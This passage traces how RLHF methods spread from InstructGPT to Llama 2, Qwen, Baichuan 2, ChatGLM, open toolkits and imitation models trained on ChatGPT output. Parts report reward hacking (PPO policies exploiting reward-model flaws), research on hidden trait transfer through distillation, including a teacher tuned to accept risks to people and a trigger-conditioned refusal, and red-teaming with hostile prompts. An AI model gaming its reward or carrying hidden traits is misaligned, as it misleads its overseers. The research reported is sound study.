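Meta had people compare the largest Llama 2-Chat with the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT, on about 4,000 prompts. Three people judged each pair of answers. Llama 2-Chat won 36% of the comparisons, tied 31.5% and lost 32.5%.

Touvron and colleagues list several reasons for caution. The prompts did not include coding or reasoning, and Llama 2 was known to be weak at coding. Its largest base model solved 29.9% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, compared with 48.1% for GPT-3.5. Judges saw only the final reply of a longer conversation. Different prompts or instructions could have changed the result, and the judges agreed with each other less on this comparison than on those with a clear winner.

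The result also depended on a paragraph of instructions to be helpful, respectful, honest and safe, which Meta placed before each prompt for both models. When Meta removed it for ChatGPT only, Llama 2-Chat's share of wins rose from 36% to 44%, and to nearly 49% on single questions. Meta's headline figure therefore comes from the version of the test that was more favorable to ChatGPT. Llama 2-Chat did well on factual questions, but judges sometimes preferred its style when both answers were correct, so those wins do not show that it made fewer errors.

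### A second template

Unlike with InstructGPT, researchers could get the base models described in the Llama 2 paper and compare their own assistants with the finished ones. Meta (2023) made the models free for research and commercial use, though companies with 700 million or more monthly users needed separate permission. Meta's *Community-driven AI innovation comes alive with Llama 2* (2023) reports more than 150,000 download requests in the first week. Meta held back the 34-billion-parameter models because it had not had time to test them sufficiently for harmful behaviour.

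Meta built on its rivals' published data but did not release its own 1.4 million comparisons or its reward models. Its paper did confirm methods that, according to Interconnects, competitors had only been rumoured to use, and it gave settings that others could copy.

Other researchers reused parts of Meta's method within months. The reward model in *UltraFeedback* (2023) uses Meta's margin loss, its batch size of 512 pairs and its single pass over the data. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) fine-tunes models on the best of 32 answers and cites Meta's paper among its sources for the procedure.

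The margin improved reward models in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), but *Skywork-Reward* (2024) tested several related losses and found no gain, and sometimes a decline. Lambert writes that using the strength of preferences never became standard practice, though *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still presents the margin as a common extension.

For Llama 3, Meta dropped the margin term from the reward model's loss because its benefit shrank as the data grew. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of training "following Llama 2", again with rejection sampling, from 10 to 30 answers per prompt. Meta replaced PPO with DPO, which needed less computation for large models and performed better in its tests.

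## Chinese developers: from ERNIE Bot to Qwen and Baichuan 2

Baidu, the search company, introduced its chatbot ERNIE Bot on 16 March 2023, three and a half months after ChatGPT and four months before Llama 2. In the announcement, Baidu (2023) listed six techniques it had used in training: supervised fine-tuning, RLHF, prompt learning, knowledge enhancement, retrieval augmentation and dialogue augmentation.

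The announcement gives no dataset sizes, doesn't describe a reward model and doesn't name a reinforcement learning algorithm, so outsiders could not check whether Baidu had followed OpenAI's version of the method, Anthropic's or its own. Baidu's chief technology officer gave a talk about two weeks later. A Chinese news report on the talk, Huanqiu's *百度CTO王海峰:文心一言落地水到渠成,带来三大产业机会*, describes supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and prompting as techniques that all large language models use. That was an exaggeration, since Google had trained LaMDA without reinforcement learning, but it suggests how quickly the recipe had come to seem standard.

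Baidu launched ERNIE Bot in a hurry. The launch relied on prerecorded demonstrations, according to Taylor (2023) in *Investors didn't think much of Baidu's ChatGPT-competitor debut*. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, admitted that the bot was not perfect and said Baidu was launching it "because the market demands it". He also promised to use feedback from users to improve the model, as OpenAI had done. For version 3.5, Baidu named "multi-type multi-stage supervised fine-tuning" and a multi-stage reward system (The Decoder, *Baidus unveils Ernie Bot 3.5*), terms that could describe many different methods.

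### Why ordinary PPO failed

In July 2023, Zheng and colleagues at Fudan University and ByteDance published a far more detailed account of the reinforcement learning stage. Their first attempts at PPO went wrong even though they had OpenAI's published settings and Anthropic's public comparisons to work from.

The researchers ran most of their experiments on a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's original LLaMA with extra pretraining on Chinese text. They fine-tuned it on a million instruction examples. For English, they trained a reward model on 160,000 of Anthropic's comparisons. For Chinese, they hired annotators to label 39,000 pairs and trained on 30,000 of them.

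During ordinary PPO, neither human judges nor GPT-4 found that answers improved as the reward rose, even though the training loss settled down as it would in a successful run. The policy had learned a few patterns that the reward model scored too highly, and it used them everywhere. The researchers call this *pattern collapse*. They found better warning signs in the length of the answers, the certainty of the next-token predictions, and the KL divergence from the starting model, all of which rose.

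The reward model's mistakes help explain the problem. For a question about who the gymnast Zou Kai is, it gave a short, correct answer a much lower score than a longer one with invented facts. Accuracy also did not show how useful a reward model would be for PPO. After 200 training steps, the reward models were about as accurate as after a full pass through the data, yet PPO worked poorly with the 200-step version. Developers usually report accuracy, so a rival could match a published figure and still have a reward model that was no good for PPO.

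### What PPO-max changed

Zheng and colleagues tried many small modifications to PPO and combined the ones that worked into a version they call *PPO-max*. One of them rescales each reward and cuts off extreme values:

$$\tilde r = \text{clip}\left(\frac{r-\bar r}{s},\ -\delta,\ \delta\right)$$

Here $\bar r$ and $s$ are the average and standard deviation of the rewards so far, and $\delta$ is the cut-off. If the average is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.5, an answer that scores 3 is four standard deviations above average. With $\delta$ set to 0.3, one of the values the researchers tried, the policy receives 0.3 for that answer, the same as for an answer that scored 1.15. So when the reward model mistakenly gives an answer an extreme score, the policy receives no more than it would for an answer slightly better than average.

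This kept training stable for a while, but the warning signs kept rising slowly, and the researchers expected a longer run to collapse too. Only two of the changes they tested gave lasting stability: the KL penalty and a bonus for keeping the policy's choice of tokens varied. They recommended the KL penalty because the bonus worked only with carefully chosen settings.

Anthropic gave the penalty a weight of 0.001 and suspected that it was unnecessary, whereas Zheng and colleagues at Fudan and ByteDance used 0.05 and called it critical. Model size may explain some of the disagreement, since Anthropic's largest reward model was much bigger and so harder to exploit. Zheng and colleagues did not test how their results changed with model size.

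They also disagreed with Anthropic about the first stage, supervised fine-tuning. When they ran PPO on a model that had skipped it, the model's language ability deteriorated badly, and they concluded that the stage was indispensable. Anthropic had trained helpful assistants directly from base models, and DeepMind had done the same in some of its Sparrow experiments. Both had started from much larger models, so the conclusion may hold only for small ones.

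PPO-max also starts the value model as a copy of the reward model and trains it alone for a while, so that its predictions are reasonable before the policy begins to change. It limits the size of each correction to the value model and the policy. The policy also trains on some pretraining text, as in OpenAI's PPO-ptx. With all these measures, PPO ran stably for 10,000 steps.

On English prompts about harmful subjects, human judges preferred the PPO-max model 62% of the time and the supervised model 5% of the time, and rated the rest as ties. On ordinary English requests, the figures were 44% and 30%. The researchers also had GPT-4 compare their models with ChatGPT on the harmful subjects. Reinforcement learning reduced the share of comparisons the English model lost from 45% to 24%, and the share the Chinese model lost from 37% to 29%. Scores on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, fell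 after PPO, but mixing in pretraining text reduced the drop.

These results come mostly from one size of model, and the researchers say they aimed for stability more than the best final performance. But the study shows how much a reader of the earlier papers still had to discover. Ouyang and colleagues had published their clip ratio, KL weight and batch sizes, but a newcomer could not learn from those numbers which settings kept a run from failing, or how to recognise a failure while the reward was still rising. Zheng and colleagues described RLHF as "a valuable but lonely direction" and released their code and reward models.

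### Qwen's borrowings from OpenAI and Anthropic

Two months later, Alibaba published *Qwen Technical Report* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2023), which describes a family of models with up to 14 billion parameters. Bai, Bai and colleagues say that their RLHF follows Ouyang and colleagues and Christiano and colleagues. They trained a Qwen model on human conversations, trained a reward model on comparisons, and then used PPO.

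For the first stage, annotators wrote conversations in a natural style, a choice the researchers credit to the InstructGPT paper. The researchers left out data that followed fixed templates, because it might limit what the model could do. They also annotated data on safety concerns, including violence, bias and pornography. They used ChatML, a format from OpenAI, to mark which text came from the user and which from the assistant. In describing the method, they don't report the total number of demonstrations or comparisons.

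Alibaba began training Qwen's reward model with preference model pretraining, a step few developers besides Anthropic had adopted. Anthropic had used votes from public websites for this step, but Bai and colleagues at Alibaba describe their data only as a vast set of comparisons. They then fine-tuned the reward model on answers from Qwen models of different sizes. To choose varied prompts for the fine-tuning, they sorted prompts with about 6,600 tags.

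These are the percentages of test pairs on which the reward model agreed with human judgements before and after the fine-tuning:

| Test comparisons | After preference pretraining | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, answers from Qwen without RLHF | 62.7 | 74.8 |
| Alibaba, answers that include Qwen with RLHF | 61.6 | 69.7 |
| Anthropic, helpfulness (base) | 76.5 | 74.0 |
| Anthropic, helpfulness (online) | 65.4 | 64.6 |
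| OpenAI, summaries | 69.6 | 70.0 |

Fine-tuning made the reward model much better at judging Qwen's answers but had little effect elsewhere. Even after fine-tuning, it was about five points less accurate when some of the answers came from models trained with RLHF. Anthropic had retrained weekly in response to the same difficulty.

Alibaba's PPO used the usual four models. Its reward model was the same size as the policy, whereas OpenAI had used a small one to save computing power. Alibaba trained only the value model for the first 50 steps. The policy then generated two answers to each prompt, which worked better in Alibaba's internal tests. The KL penalty had a weight of 0.04, twice OpenAI's, and the researchers normalised the rewards using a running average. PPO-max also trains the value model first and normalises rewards, but the Qwen researchers cite no source for either technique and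 could have arrived at both independently.

Alibaba also mixed pretraining text into PPO to reduce the alignment tax, the loss of other abilities during assistant training. Bai and colleagues at Alibaba report that, with their reward model, the KL penalty was enough to protect common sense and reading comprehension, though not mathematics or coding. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI had found that a stronger KL penalty could not fully restore lost test scores. Alibaba needed much more pretraining text than PPO data for the mixing to work. Giving that text too much weight interfered with learning from the reward model, while too little had hardly any effect. Bai and colleagues don't disclose the weight they chose.

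To test the result, three annotators ranked models' answers to 300 instructions in Chinese. The version of Qwen trained with RLHF did significantly better than the supervised versions but worse than GPT-4. The report lists Qwen-Chat, but not the improved Qwen-Chat-RLHF, among the models Alibaba was releasing, so it is unclear whether outsiders received the model trained with PPO.

### Baichuan 2's mixture of sources

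Baichuan, a Chinese AI company, also published its training method in September 2023. *Baichuan 2* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) describes two chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Baichuan trained them in the same three stages as InstructGPT, in the same order, but took the details from several companies that had published earlier.

Baichuan collected more than 100,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning, about eight times as many as OpenAI had used for InstructGPT. Its human labellers followed principles "similar to Claude", Anthropic's assistant. Anthropic's Constitutional AI method had used a language model, rather than people, to apply its principles. A senior labeller at Baichuan checked a sample of each group's work and rejected batches that failed the check.

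The reward model's loss is, as in Meta's paper, "consistent with" the one in the InstructGPT paper. Yang and colleagues do not mention the margin that Meta had added to it. Their labels for how much better one answer is than another closely resemble Meta's, and the reward model's accuracy followed the same pattern:

| How much better the preferred answer was | Reward model's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unsure | 54.5% |
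| Negligibly better | 61.1% |
| Slightly better | 70.2% |
| Better | 77.8% |
| Significantly better | 81.5% |

Unlike Meta, which had kept its rivals' comparisons in its training mixture, Baichuan trained its reward model only on answers from Baichuan 2 models. It had found that answers from other companies' models and from public datasets did not make the reward model more accurate. Meta had reported only that it saw no harm in keeping its rivals' data, so the two findings are compatible.

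Baichuan trained only the value model for 20 steps, then ran PPO for 350 iterations. A KL penalty kept the policy close to the supervised model. Its weight fell from 0.2 to 0.005, which let the policy move further from that model as training went on.

| | InstructGPT | Qwen | Baichuan 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | about 13,000 | total not given | over 100,000 |
| KL penalty weight | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.2, falling to 0.005 |
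| PPO clip ratio | 0.2 | not given | 0.1 |
| Pretraining text mixed into PPO | yes | yes | not mentioned |

The different KL penalty weights show that Alibaba and Baichuan adopted OpenAI's procedure without simply copying its settings. They don't measure how cautious each company was, because the effect of a KL penalty depends on the scale of the rewards, and each company trained its own reward model.

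To make its models safer, Baichuan had ten specialists with experience in internet security write the first prompts, which led to about 1,000 annotated examples. The specialists then supervised 50 outsourced workers, who produced 200,000 hostile prompts while trying to provoke a trained model into harmful answers. Baichuan's method was one of the closest copies of InstructGPT's, but it also included DPO, a technique that would later replace part of that method. Baichuan first used DPO to fix specific weaknesses for which it had little annotated data, then ran PPO with a reward model that covered both helpfulness and harmlessness. Yang and colleagues reported that this made the models considerably less harmful and left helpfulness about the same.

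### ChatGLM's corrections to the reward

Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University built ChatGLM, a public chatbot that competed with ERNIE Bot. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (Hou, Niu and colleagues, 2024) describes how they trained it with human feedback. The larger of the two models they tested has 32 billion parameters, and its version number, 2310, suggests that it dates from October 2023. The paper calls InstructGPT's approach the standard for the work that followed, and most of what it adds concerns problems in applying that approach to a working product.

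The researchers collected 221,866 comparisons. For each one, an annotator chose the better of two answers, considering helpfulness and safety together. Safety included avoiding content that might provoke controversy. The researchers discarded ties and circular sets of choices, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

People tend to prefer longer answers, and a reward model can learn to reward length itself. To prevent this, Hou and colleagues grouped the comparisons by the difference in length between the two answers, then balanced each group so that the longer answer won as often as it lost. Suppose a group has 1,000 pairs whose answers differ by 100 to 120 tokens, and the longer answer won 600 times. Dropping 200 of those 600 pairs leaves 400 wins and 400 losses, so the reward model can no longer use length to predict the winner in that group. The correction was incomplete, and answers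 from the 32-billion-parameter model still grew from an average of 306 tokens to 380 during PPO.

Another correction dealt with differences between tasks. The reward model gave typically higher scores to some kinds of prompt than to others, whatever the quality of the answer. Before PPO, Hou and colleagues therefore had the model write one reference answer to each prompt, and during PPO they rewarded only the improvement over it:

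$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{reference}}) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Suppose a new poem scores 3.2 and the reference poem 3.0, while a new solution to a mathematics problem scores 0 and the reference solution −1. On raw scores, the poem looks far better than the solution. The correction subtracts the reference score, so the reward before the KL penalty is 0.2 for the poem and 1 for the solution. The first answers in training are about as good as the references, so the corrected reward also starts near zero, which helped keep PPO stable.

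PPO still damaged some abilities that the supervised stage had taught. The model sometimes produced invalid JSON, a data format meant to be read by other software, and it stopped calling itself ChatGLM. OpenAI had handled a similar problem by mixing pretraining text into PPO, but Hou and colleagues instead mixed in a small number of human-written demonstrations for the affected tasks.

In a test with 400 Chinese instructions, annotators preferred the PPO model 30% of the time and the supervised model 15% of the time, and called 55% ties. This 15-point difference is the paper's headline result. The gain varied widely by task. The PPO model won 40% of comparisons and lost 8% in creative writing, but won 16% and lost 14% in mathematics. The researchers suggest that human preferences depend more on style and format than on careful reasoning, so a model trained on those preferences improves most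 where style matters.

### One reward model for many standards

Anthropic, DeepMind and Meta had all faced the problem that people want different things from different kinds of answer. Meta had trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, instead describes a single reward model that receives a written instruction identifying the kind of answer it is scoring, such as code or poetry. Sparrow's rule model had similarly taken the text of a rule as part of its input. InternLM2's reward model learned from 2.4 million comparisons.

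InternLM2's developers ran three rounds of PPO. After each round, they looked for tricks the policy had learned and added comparisons that penalised them. Between 20 and 100 comparisons were enough to largely suppress a trick. They also mixed in pretraining text, a technique they credit to InstructGPT. They used about half as much pretraining text as PPO data, whereas Alibaba had needed far more pretraining text than PPO data. InternLM2's scores on standard exams hardly changed during this stage. The two developers' models, reward models and weights all differed, so their results do not establish how much pretraining text is needed.

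### The move from PPO to DPO

PPO was expensive. According to Hou and colleagues, training a 32-billion-parameter model took at least 8 or 16 servers, each with eight high-end Nvidia processors, for two to three days. Writing answers took up more than 80% of the time. DPO avoids this by training on answers that already exist, with the loss

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}\right)$$

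This is the reward model's loss from InstructGPT, except that each score is $\beta$ times the log-ratio of the answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, and training has raised the log-probability of the chosen answer by 5 and lowered that of the rejected answer by 5. The two scores then differ by 1 and the loss is 0.31, the same as for a reward model that scores the answers 1.5 and 0.5. The policy learns directly from the comparison, so DPO needs no value model, and a developer can run it with much the same software as supervised fine-tuning.

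Hou and colleagues tried both methods. They still trained a reward model for DPO, which they used to select pairs of better and worse answers. GPT-4 then scored the results out of 10 on AlignBench, a set of 683 questions in Chinese:

| Model | Supervised only | With DPO | With PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM3, 6 billion parameters | 4.58 | 4.80 | 4.90 |
| ChatGLM, 32 billion parameters | 6.37 | 6.68 | 6.75 |

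PPO was slightly better at both model sizes, but DPO achieved most of the same improvement. The scores may understate PPO's advantage, because GPT-4 tends to give higher scores to long answers and the DPO models produced longer ones. Even so, a company short of processors could reasonably decide that the difference did not justify the extra computation.

DeepSeek chose DPO for its first general language models, which it described in January 2024. For comparison with their own models, Hou and colleagues list AlignBench scores of 6.43 for DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter chat model without DPO and 6.69 with it.

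Alibaba had followed InstructGPT closely in 2023, but for Qwen2 in 2024 it replaced PPO with DPO. It first trained the model on a fixed set of comparisons. The model then generated several new answers to each prompt, a reward model selected the best and the worst, and Alibaba applied DPO to that pair. This second stage restored one advantage of PPO, because the model was again learning from its own latest answers. Alibaba still needed supervised fine-tuning and a reward model, although it no longer used PPO to connect them as OpenAI had.

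## Public training code and models trained on ChatGPT's answers

In 2023, developers who couldn't afford to hire annotators could still build something like ChatGPT. They could download training code and public preference data, such as the Anthropic comparisons that Meta also used. More cheaply, they could collect ChatGPT's answers and train a model to imitate them.

### TRL and trlX

The code library TRL is older than InstructGPT. *trlX* (Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues, 2023) describes TRL's first version as a small reimplementation of Ziegler and colleagues' 2019 reinforcement learning method, used to train a model to write with a particular sentiment. TRL's developers later extended it to larger models.

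Havrilla and colleagues' library, trlX, came from the research group CarperAI. *Implementing RLHF*, a Weights & Biases tutorial from soon after ChatGPT's release, uses trlX to reproduce Stiennon and colleagues' work on summaries. Havrilla and colleagues reproduced both that work and Anthropic's helpful assistant, running all three stages on models with up to 20 billion parameters. For summaries, annotators preferred the two largest PPO models to their supervised versions more than 70% of the time. For the assistant, they preferred the PPO model at least 60% of the time at every size.

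The project took its comparisons from Anthropic, its method of saving memory by sharing layers from DeepMind's Sparrow, and its annotators' definitions of correct and harmful answers from OpenAI's instructions. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 generated some of the conversations used as prompts for PPO.

Havrilla and colleagues also tried PPO without supervised fine-tuning, which Anthropic had done successfully and Zheng and colleagues had found disastrous. It worked only for their two largest models, with about 7 and 20 billion parameters. Size seems to matter, but it can't fully explain the difference, because Zheng and colleagues had mostly used a 7-billion-parameter model too.

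Skipping the supervised stage also protected test scores. These are the 20-billion-parameter model's percentages of correct answers:

| Test | Base model | Supervised only | Supervised, then PPO | PPO only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 53.5 | 46.2 | 46.3 | 54.8 |
| LAMBADA (predicting a passage's last word) | 72.0 | 50.5 | 52.9 | 61.8 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 25.9 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 22.7 |

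The researchers concluded that the alignment tax comes mainly from supervised fine-tuning. However, they let PPO change only eight of the model's layers and used a lower learning rate for it, which limited the damage it could do. They also did not test translation, where PPO had caused nearly all of OpenAI's performance loss.

### DeepSpeed-Chat

Microsoft's DeepSpeed-Chat, released in April 2023, was a deliberate copy of InstructGPT's pipeline. In *DeepSpeed-Chat*, Yao, Aminabadi and colleagues (2023) aimed for "one-to-one correspondence" with its three steps. They also included two optional features that they say other projects often left out: mixing pretraining text into PPO and keeping a running average of the model's weights.

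One command ran the whole sequence on OPT, a family of public base models. On eight Nvidia A100 processors, supervised fine-tuning of the 13-billion-parameter version took 2.5 hours, training the reward model took 15 minutes, and PPO took 10.8 hours. On 64 processors, PPO for a 175-billion-parameter model, the size of the largest InstructGPT, took 20 hours and cost about $5,120. That run made one pass through about 132,000 prompts, roughly half the number of answers in OpenAI's PPO run.

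These figures concern speed and cost. Yao and colleagues illustrate quality with a conversation in which the assistant calls itself "a big fan of Microsoft". Their reward model had only 350 million parameters. Zheng and colleagues' failures show that PPO can finish without improving the answers. Microsoft had made the computation cheap, but users still had to find good demonstrations and comparisons.

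### OpenAssistant's volunteers

To supply that data, more than 13,500 volunteers in the OpenAssistant project built a public collection of 161,443 messages in 35 languages, described in *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023). Some volunteers wrote as the user and others as the assistant, and they ranked alternative replies to the same message. About 89% of the annotators identified as male, and their median age was 26.

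The researchers used the data for all three stages, but reinforcement learning with PPO had mixed results. The 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained this way scored 1068 on a chess-style rating of chatbots, compared with 979 for the supervised model. On the programming test HumanEval, it solved 15% of the problems, while the supervised model solved 20%. ChatGPT had a rating of 1110 and solved 72% of the HumanEval problems.

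Kilcher and colleagues suspected that their rankings were partly to blame. OpenAssistant's volunteers had ranked answers written by other volunteers, rather than answers written by models, as OpenAI's contractors had. A reward model trained on human writing may not detect the mistakes made by the model it is used to train. The OpenAssistant researchers had not yet tested this explanation, but it fits Alibaba's results for Qwen, where the reward model became much better at judging Qwen's answers after training on them.

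### Details missing from OpenAI's papers

In their October 2023 blog post *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Liu and von Werra reproduced OpenAI's 2019 experiments on writing style. OpenAI had published the code, but some of the data was lost or corrupted. The original program also ran only on one kind of Amazon server, which cost about $31 an hour.

One important difference lay in Adam, a standard method for turning gradients into weight changes. Adam divides each change by a measure of recent gradient size, $\sqrt{v_t}$, plus a small constant $\epsilon$ that prevents division by zero. OpenAI had used the software library TensorFlow, while most later projects used PyTorch, which treats the constant differently:

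$$\text{TensorFlow: } \sqrt{v_t}+\epsilon \qquad\qquad \text{PyTorch: } \sqrt{v_t}+\epsilon\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}$$

Here $t$ is the number of the training step, and $\beta_2$ is usually 0.999. At the first step, PyTorch therefore shrinks the constant to about a thirtieth of its TensorFlow value, which makes early changes larger. A rival could copy every published setting and still get a different result. In a test of the first two rounds of training, one token became 1.81 times as probable with PyTorch, while no token became more than 1.23 times as probable with OpenAI's code. PPO's clip also took effect 4.4 times as often with PyTorch.

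A follow-up paper from March 2024, *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, examines Stiennon and colleagues' work on summaries and lists more than 20 implementation details. One is the reason some copies never learn to stop writing. Programmers often use the same token to mark the end of an answer and to fill empty space in a batch. Training ignores the filler, so it also ignores the end marker. The researchers suspect that OpenAI gave any summary without an end marker a fixed score of −1, which would also have discouraged long summaries. They found a missing square root in Stiennon and colleagues' description of the reward model's starting weights.

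With these details in place, the best 6.9-billion-parameter policy beat human-written summaries nearly 80% of the time, with GPT-3.5 as the judge. Two runs of a 1-billion-parameter model earned higher rewards than the other runs but won less than 20% of the time, and one of these policies had started writing words without spaces.

### Alpaca and Vicuna

Stanford released Alpaca in March 2023. Its developers fine-tuned LLaMA on instructions and answers written by an OpenAI model. Vicuna's developers used instructions from people, but language models wrote the answers. Neither team trained a reward model or ran PPO.

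Alpaca and Vicuna were trained to imitate answers from OpenAI's models. OpenAI's training had already shaped the tone, layout and refusals of those answers, so Alpaca and Vicuna could pick up habits that human feedback had encouraged in OpenAI's models without using any human feedback of their own. Vicuna's developers claimed that it reached 90% of the quality of ChatGPT and Bard.

### Copied style and copied ability

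In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested such claims by training GPT-2 and LLaMA models, with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, to imitate ChatGPT. Their main dataset contained about 50,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a site where people posted their ChatGPT sessions, along with 27,000 answers from a research collection and 10,000 examples from chatbots on Discord. All of it was already public, so they did not need to query ChatGPT for this dataset.

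About 70 crowdworkers compared the copies with ChatGPT on 255 new prompts. They rated about 70% of the best copy's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But the copies did no better than their base models on tests of knowledge and programming, and sometimes did worse. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 20 before the training and 15 after it, while ChatGPT scored 31.

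The researchers then measured how closely LLaMA's style matched ChatGPT's. A second ChatGPT answer to the same prompt shows how much agreement is realistic:

| | LLaMA before training | After 150 million tokens of imitation data | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% |
| Has an authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 98% | 98% |
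| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

In one example, a model trained to imitate ChatGPT answered a technical question about actor-critic methods. Its answer had an overview, a list and a closing summary, like ChatGPT's, but every statement was wrong. Crowdworkers without specialist knowledge could easily miss the errors.

Imitation did help on a narrow task. When Gudibande and colleagues instead trained the 13-billion-parameter model on 6,000 examples resembling Natural Questions, its score on that benchmark rose from 20 to 27. Their negative result therefore applies to broad imitation by fairly weak base models. They expected better base models to help far more than additional ChatGPT text.

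Models trained on ChatGPT's answers also produced less toxic text, because they learned to decline requests much as ChatGPT did. A developer could therefore get some of ChatGPT's safety behaviour without writing rules or hiring people to judge harmful answers.

### Grok and OpenAI's policy

In December 2023, a user of Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, posted a screenshot of Grok declining to answer because of "OpenAI's use case policy", according to The Hindu.

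Igor Babuschkin, an engineer at xAI, replied that the web was full of ChatGPT's output and that xAI had accidentally picked some up in Grok's training data. He called the problem very rare, promised to fix it in later versions and said that xAI had used no OpenAI code. The Daily Dot reports that many people did not believe the explanation.

It was at least plausible, since Gudibande and colleagues had found enough public ChatGPT text seven months earlier to build a large dataset. The screenshot cannot show whether xAI collected such text by accident or on purpose, but either way the reference to OpenAI almost certainly came from such text. Running PPO with xAI's own labellers would not lead Grok to cite a competitor's policy.

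### Similarity as evidence

Most shared habits do not show which company they came from. If two assistants both use lists and cautious closing paragraphs, their developers may have used similar training methods, or one model may have learned from the other's text. The second is possible even if a developer hired its own writers. Kilcher and colleagues warn that some OpenAssistant volunteers may have used automated tools, and Gudibande and colleagues note that language models were already helping crowdworkers write training data.

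Anthropic's assistant of April 2022 and DeepMind's Sparrow appeared before ChatGPT, so ChatGPT's answers cannot explain their behavior. Models trained in 2023 or later provide weaker evidence about the training method, unless their developers can show that the training text contained no output from other assistants.

OpenAssistant, by contrast, used InstructGPT's three stages with text written mostly by volunteers, and users described its models as "less robotic" than commercial ones. Kilcher and colleagues present this only as anecdote, but it fits the idea that much of an assistant's style comes from its training examples.

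Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to measure copying from similarity alone. In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, they had a language model rate, from 1 to 5, how closely different assistants' answers resembled those of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Alibaba's Qwen-Max scored 4.17 and DeepSeek-V3 scored 4.10, close to the 4.24 of an earlier version of GPT-4o. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 3.74 and Meta's Llama 3.1 scored 3.63.

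As a check, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on GPT-4o's answers. On one set of prompts, its score rose from 3.55 after one pass through the data to 4.22 after three. Copying therefore raises the score, but a high score could also result from similar instructions to annotators. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) uses a stricter test for AI agents, counting only "spontaneous convergence not required by instructions". This excludes similarities that the task requires, but shared training methods could still produce the remaining similarities.

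### Traits that pass between models

Training one model on another's output is called *distillation*, and it can pass on more than writing style. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) examined a coding agent trained on records of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's work. The agent had learned Claude's full range of actions, though it relied more heavily on a few of them.

Tang and Yen (2026) found in *Imprinting* that a trait can pass from one model to another through text that does not mention it. They trained one version of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B to accept risks to people in pursuit of a goal, and another to avoid them. Both versions answered the same science and reasoning questions, and the researchers trained smaller models, including IBM's Granite-4.1-8B, on only the correct answers. In later tests, Granite avoided the harmful option 52% of the time after training on the cautious version's answers and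 28% after training on the other version's.

About 2% of the tokens accounted for much of this effect. At those positions, the two teachers would have chosen different next tokens, often ordinary words or formatting. When Tang and Yen excluded these tokens from training, the gap for Granite fell from 23 percentage points to 10. The effect was weaker with teachers built from a Mistral model, and almost absent when Granite learned from those teachers.

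Other experiments suggest that hidden transfer is fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) told a model to love a certain animal, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a second model on those numbers. The second model sometimes picked up the preference, but only when they trained a small set of added weights, a technique called LoRA, rather than all the weights. The effect also depended on the prompt. In one test, the second model named wolves 50% of the time with the system prompt used in training and 13% with an empty one, compared with 9% before training.

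Models seem to need more direct training to learn a teacher model's refusals. Tang and Yen's training answers contained no refusals, and their student models showed no consistent change in how often they refused harmful requests. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) reports that models trained on a teacher's text picked up little of its tendency to refuse whenever a secret trigger appeared. ChatGPT's refusals were much easier to copy because users posted them online along with the requests that prompted them.

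## Which parts were copied and which were developed independently

Research papers are better evidence of copying than finished assistants, because papers usually cite the work they build on. A developer demonstrably copied part of the recipe if it credited the method to a rival, trained on the rival's data or used the rival's code.

Reused data is the strongest evidence of copying, because it can't be a coincidence. Meta used 166,353 comparisons that could only have come from Anthropic. Among the large companies, Alibaba came closest to reusing code when it adopted OpenAI's ChatML format. Citations are weaker evidence, because authors sometimes cite a paper for a resemblance they noticed later. Meta and Baichuan both describe their reward model's loss as "consistent with" the one in the InstructGPT paper. This shows that the formulas match, but not where either company first learned its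 formula.

A similarity is even weaker evidence of copying when the developer credits no one for it. For example, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all used a PPO clip ratio of 0.2, but each could have taken it from Schulman and colleagues, who published good results with that value in 2017.

How much a match proves depends on how likely it would be without copying:

$$\frac{P(\text{copied} \mid \text{match})}{P(\text{not copied} \mid \text{match})} = \frac{P(\text{match} \mid \text{copied})}{P(\text{match} \mid \text{not copied})} \times \frac{P(\text{copied})}{P(\text{not copied})}$$

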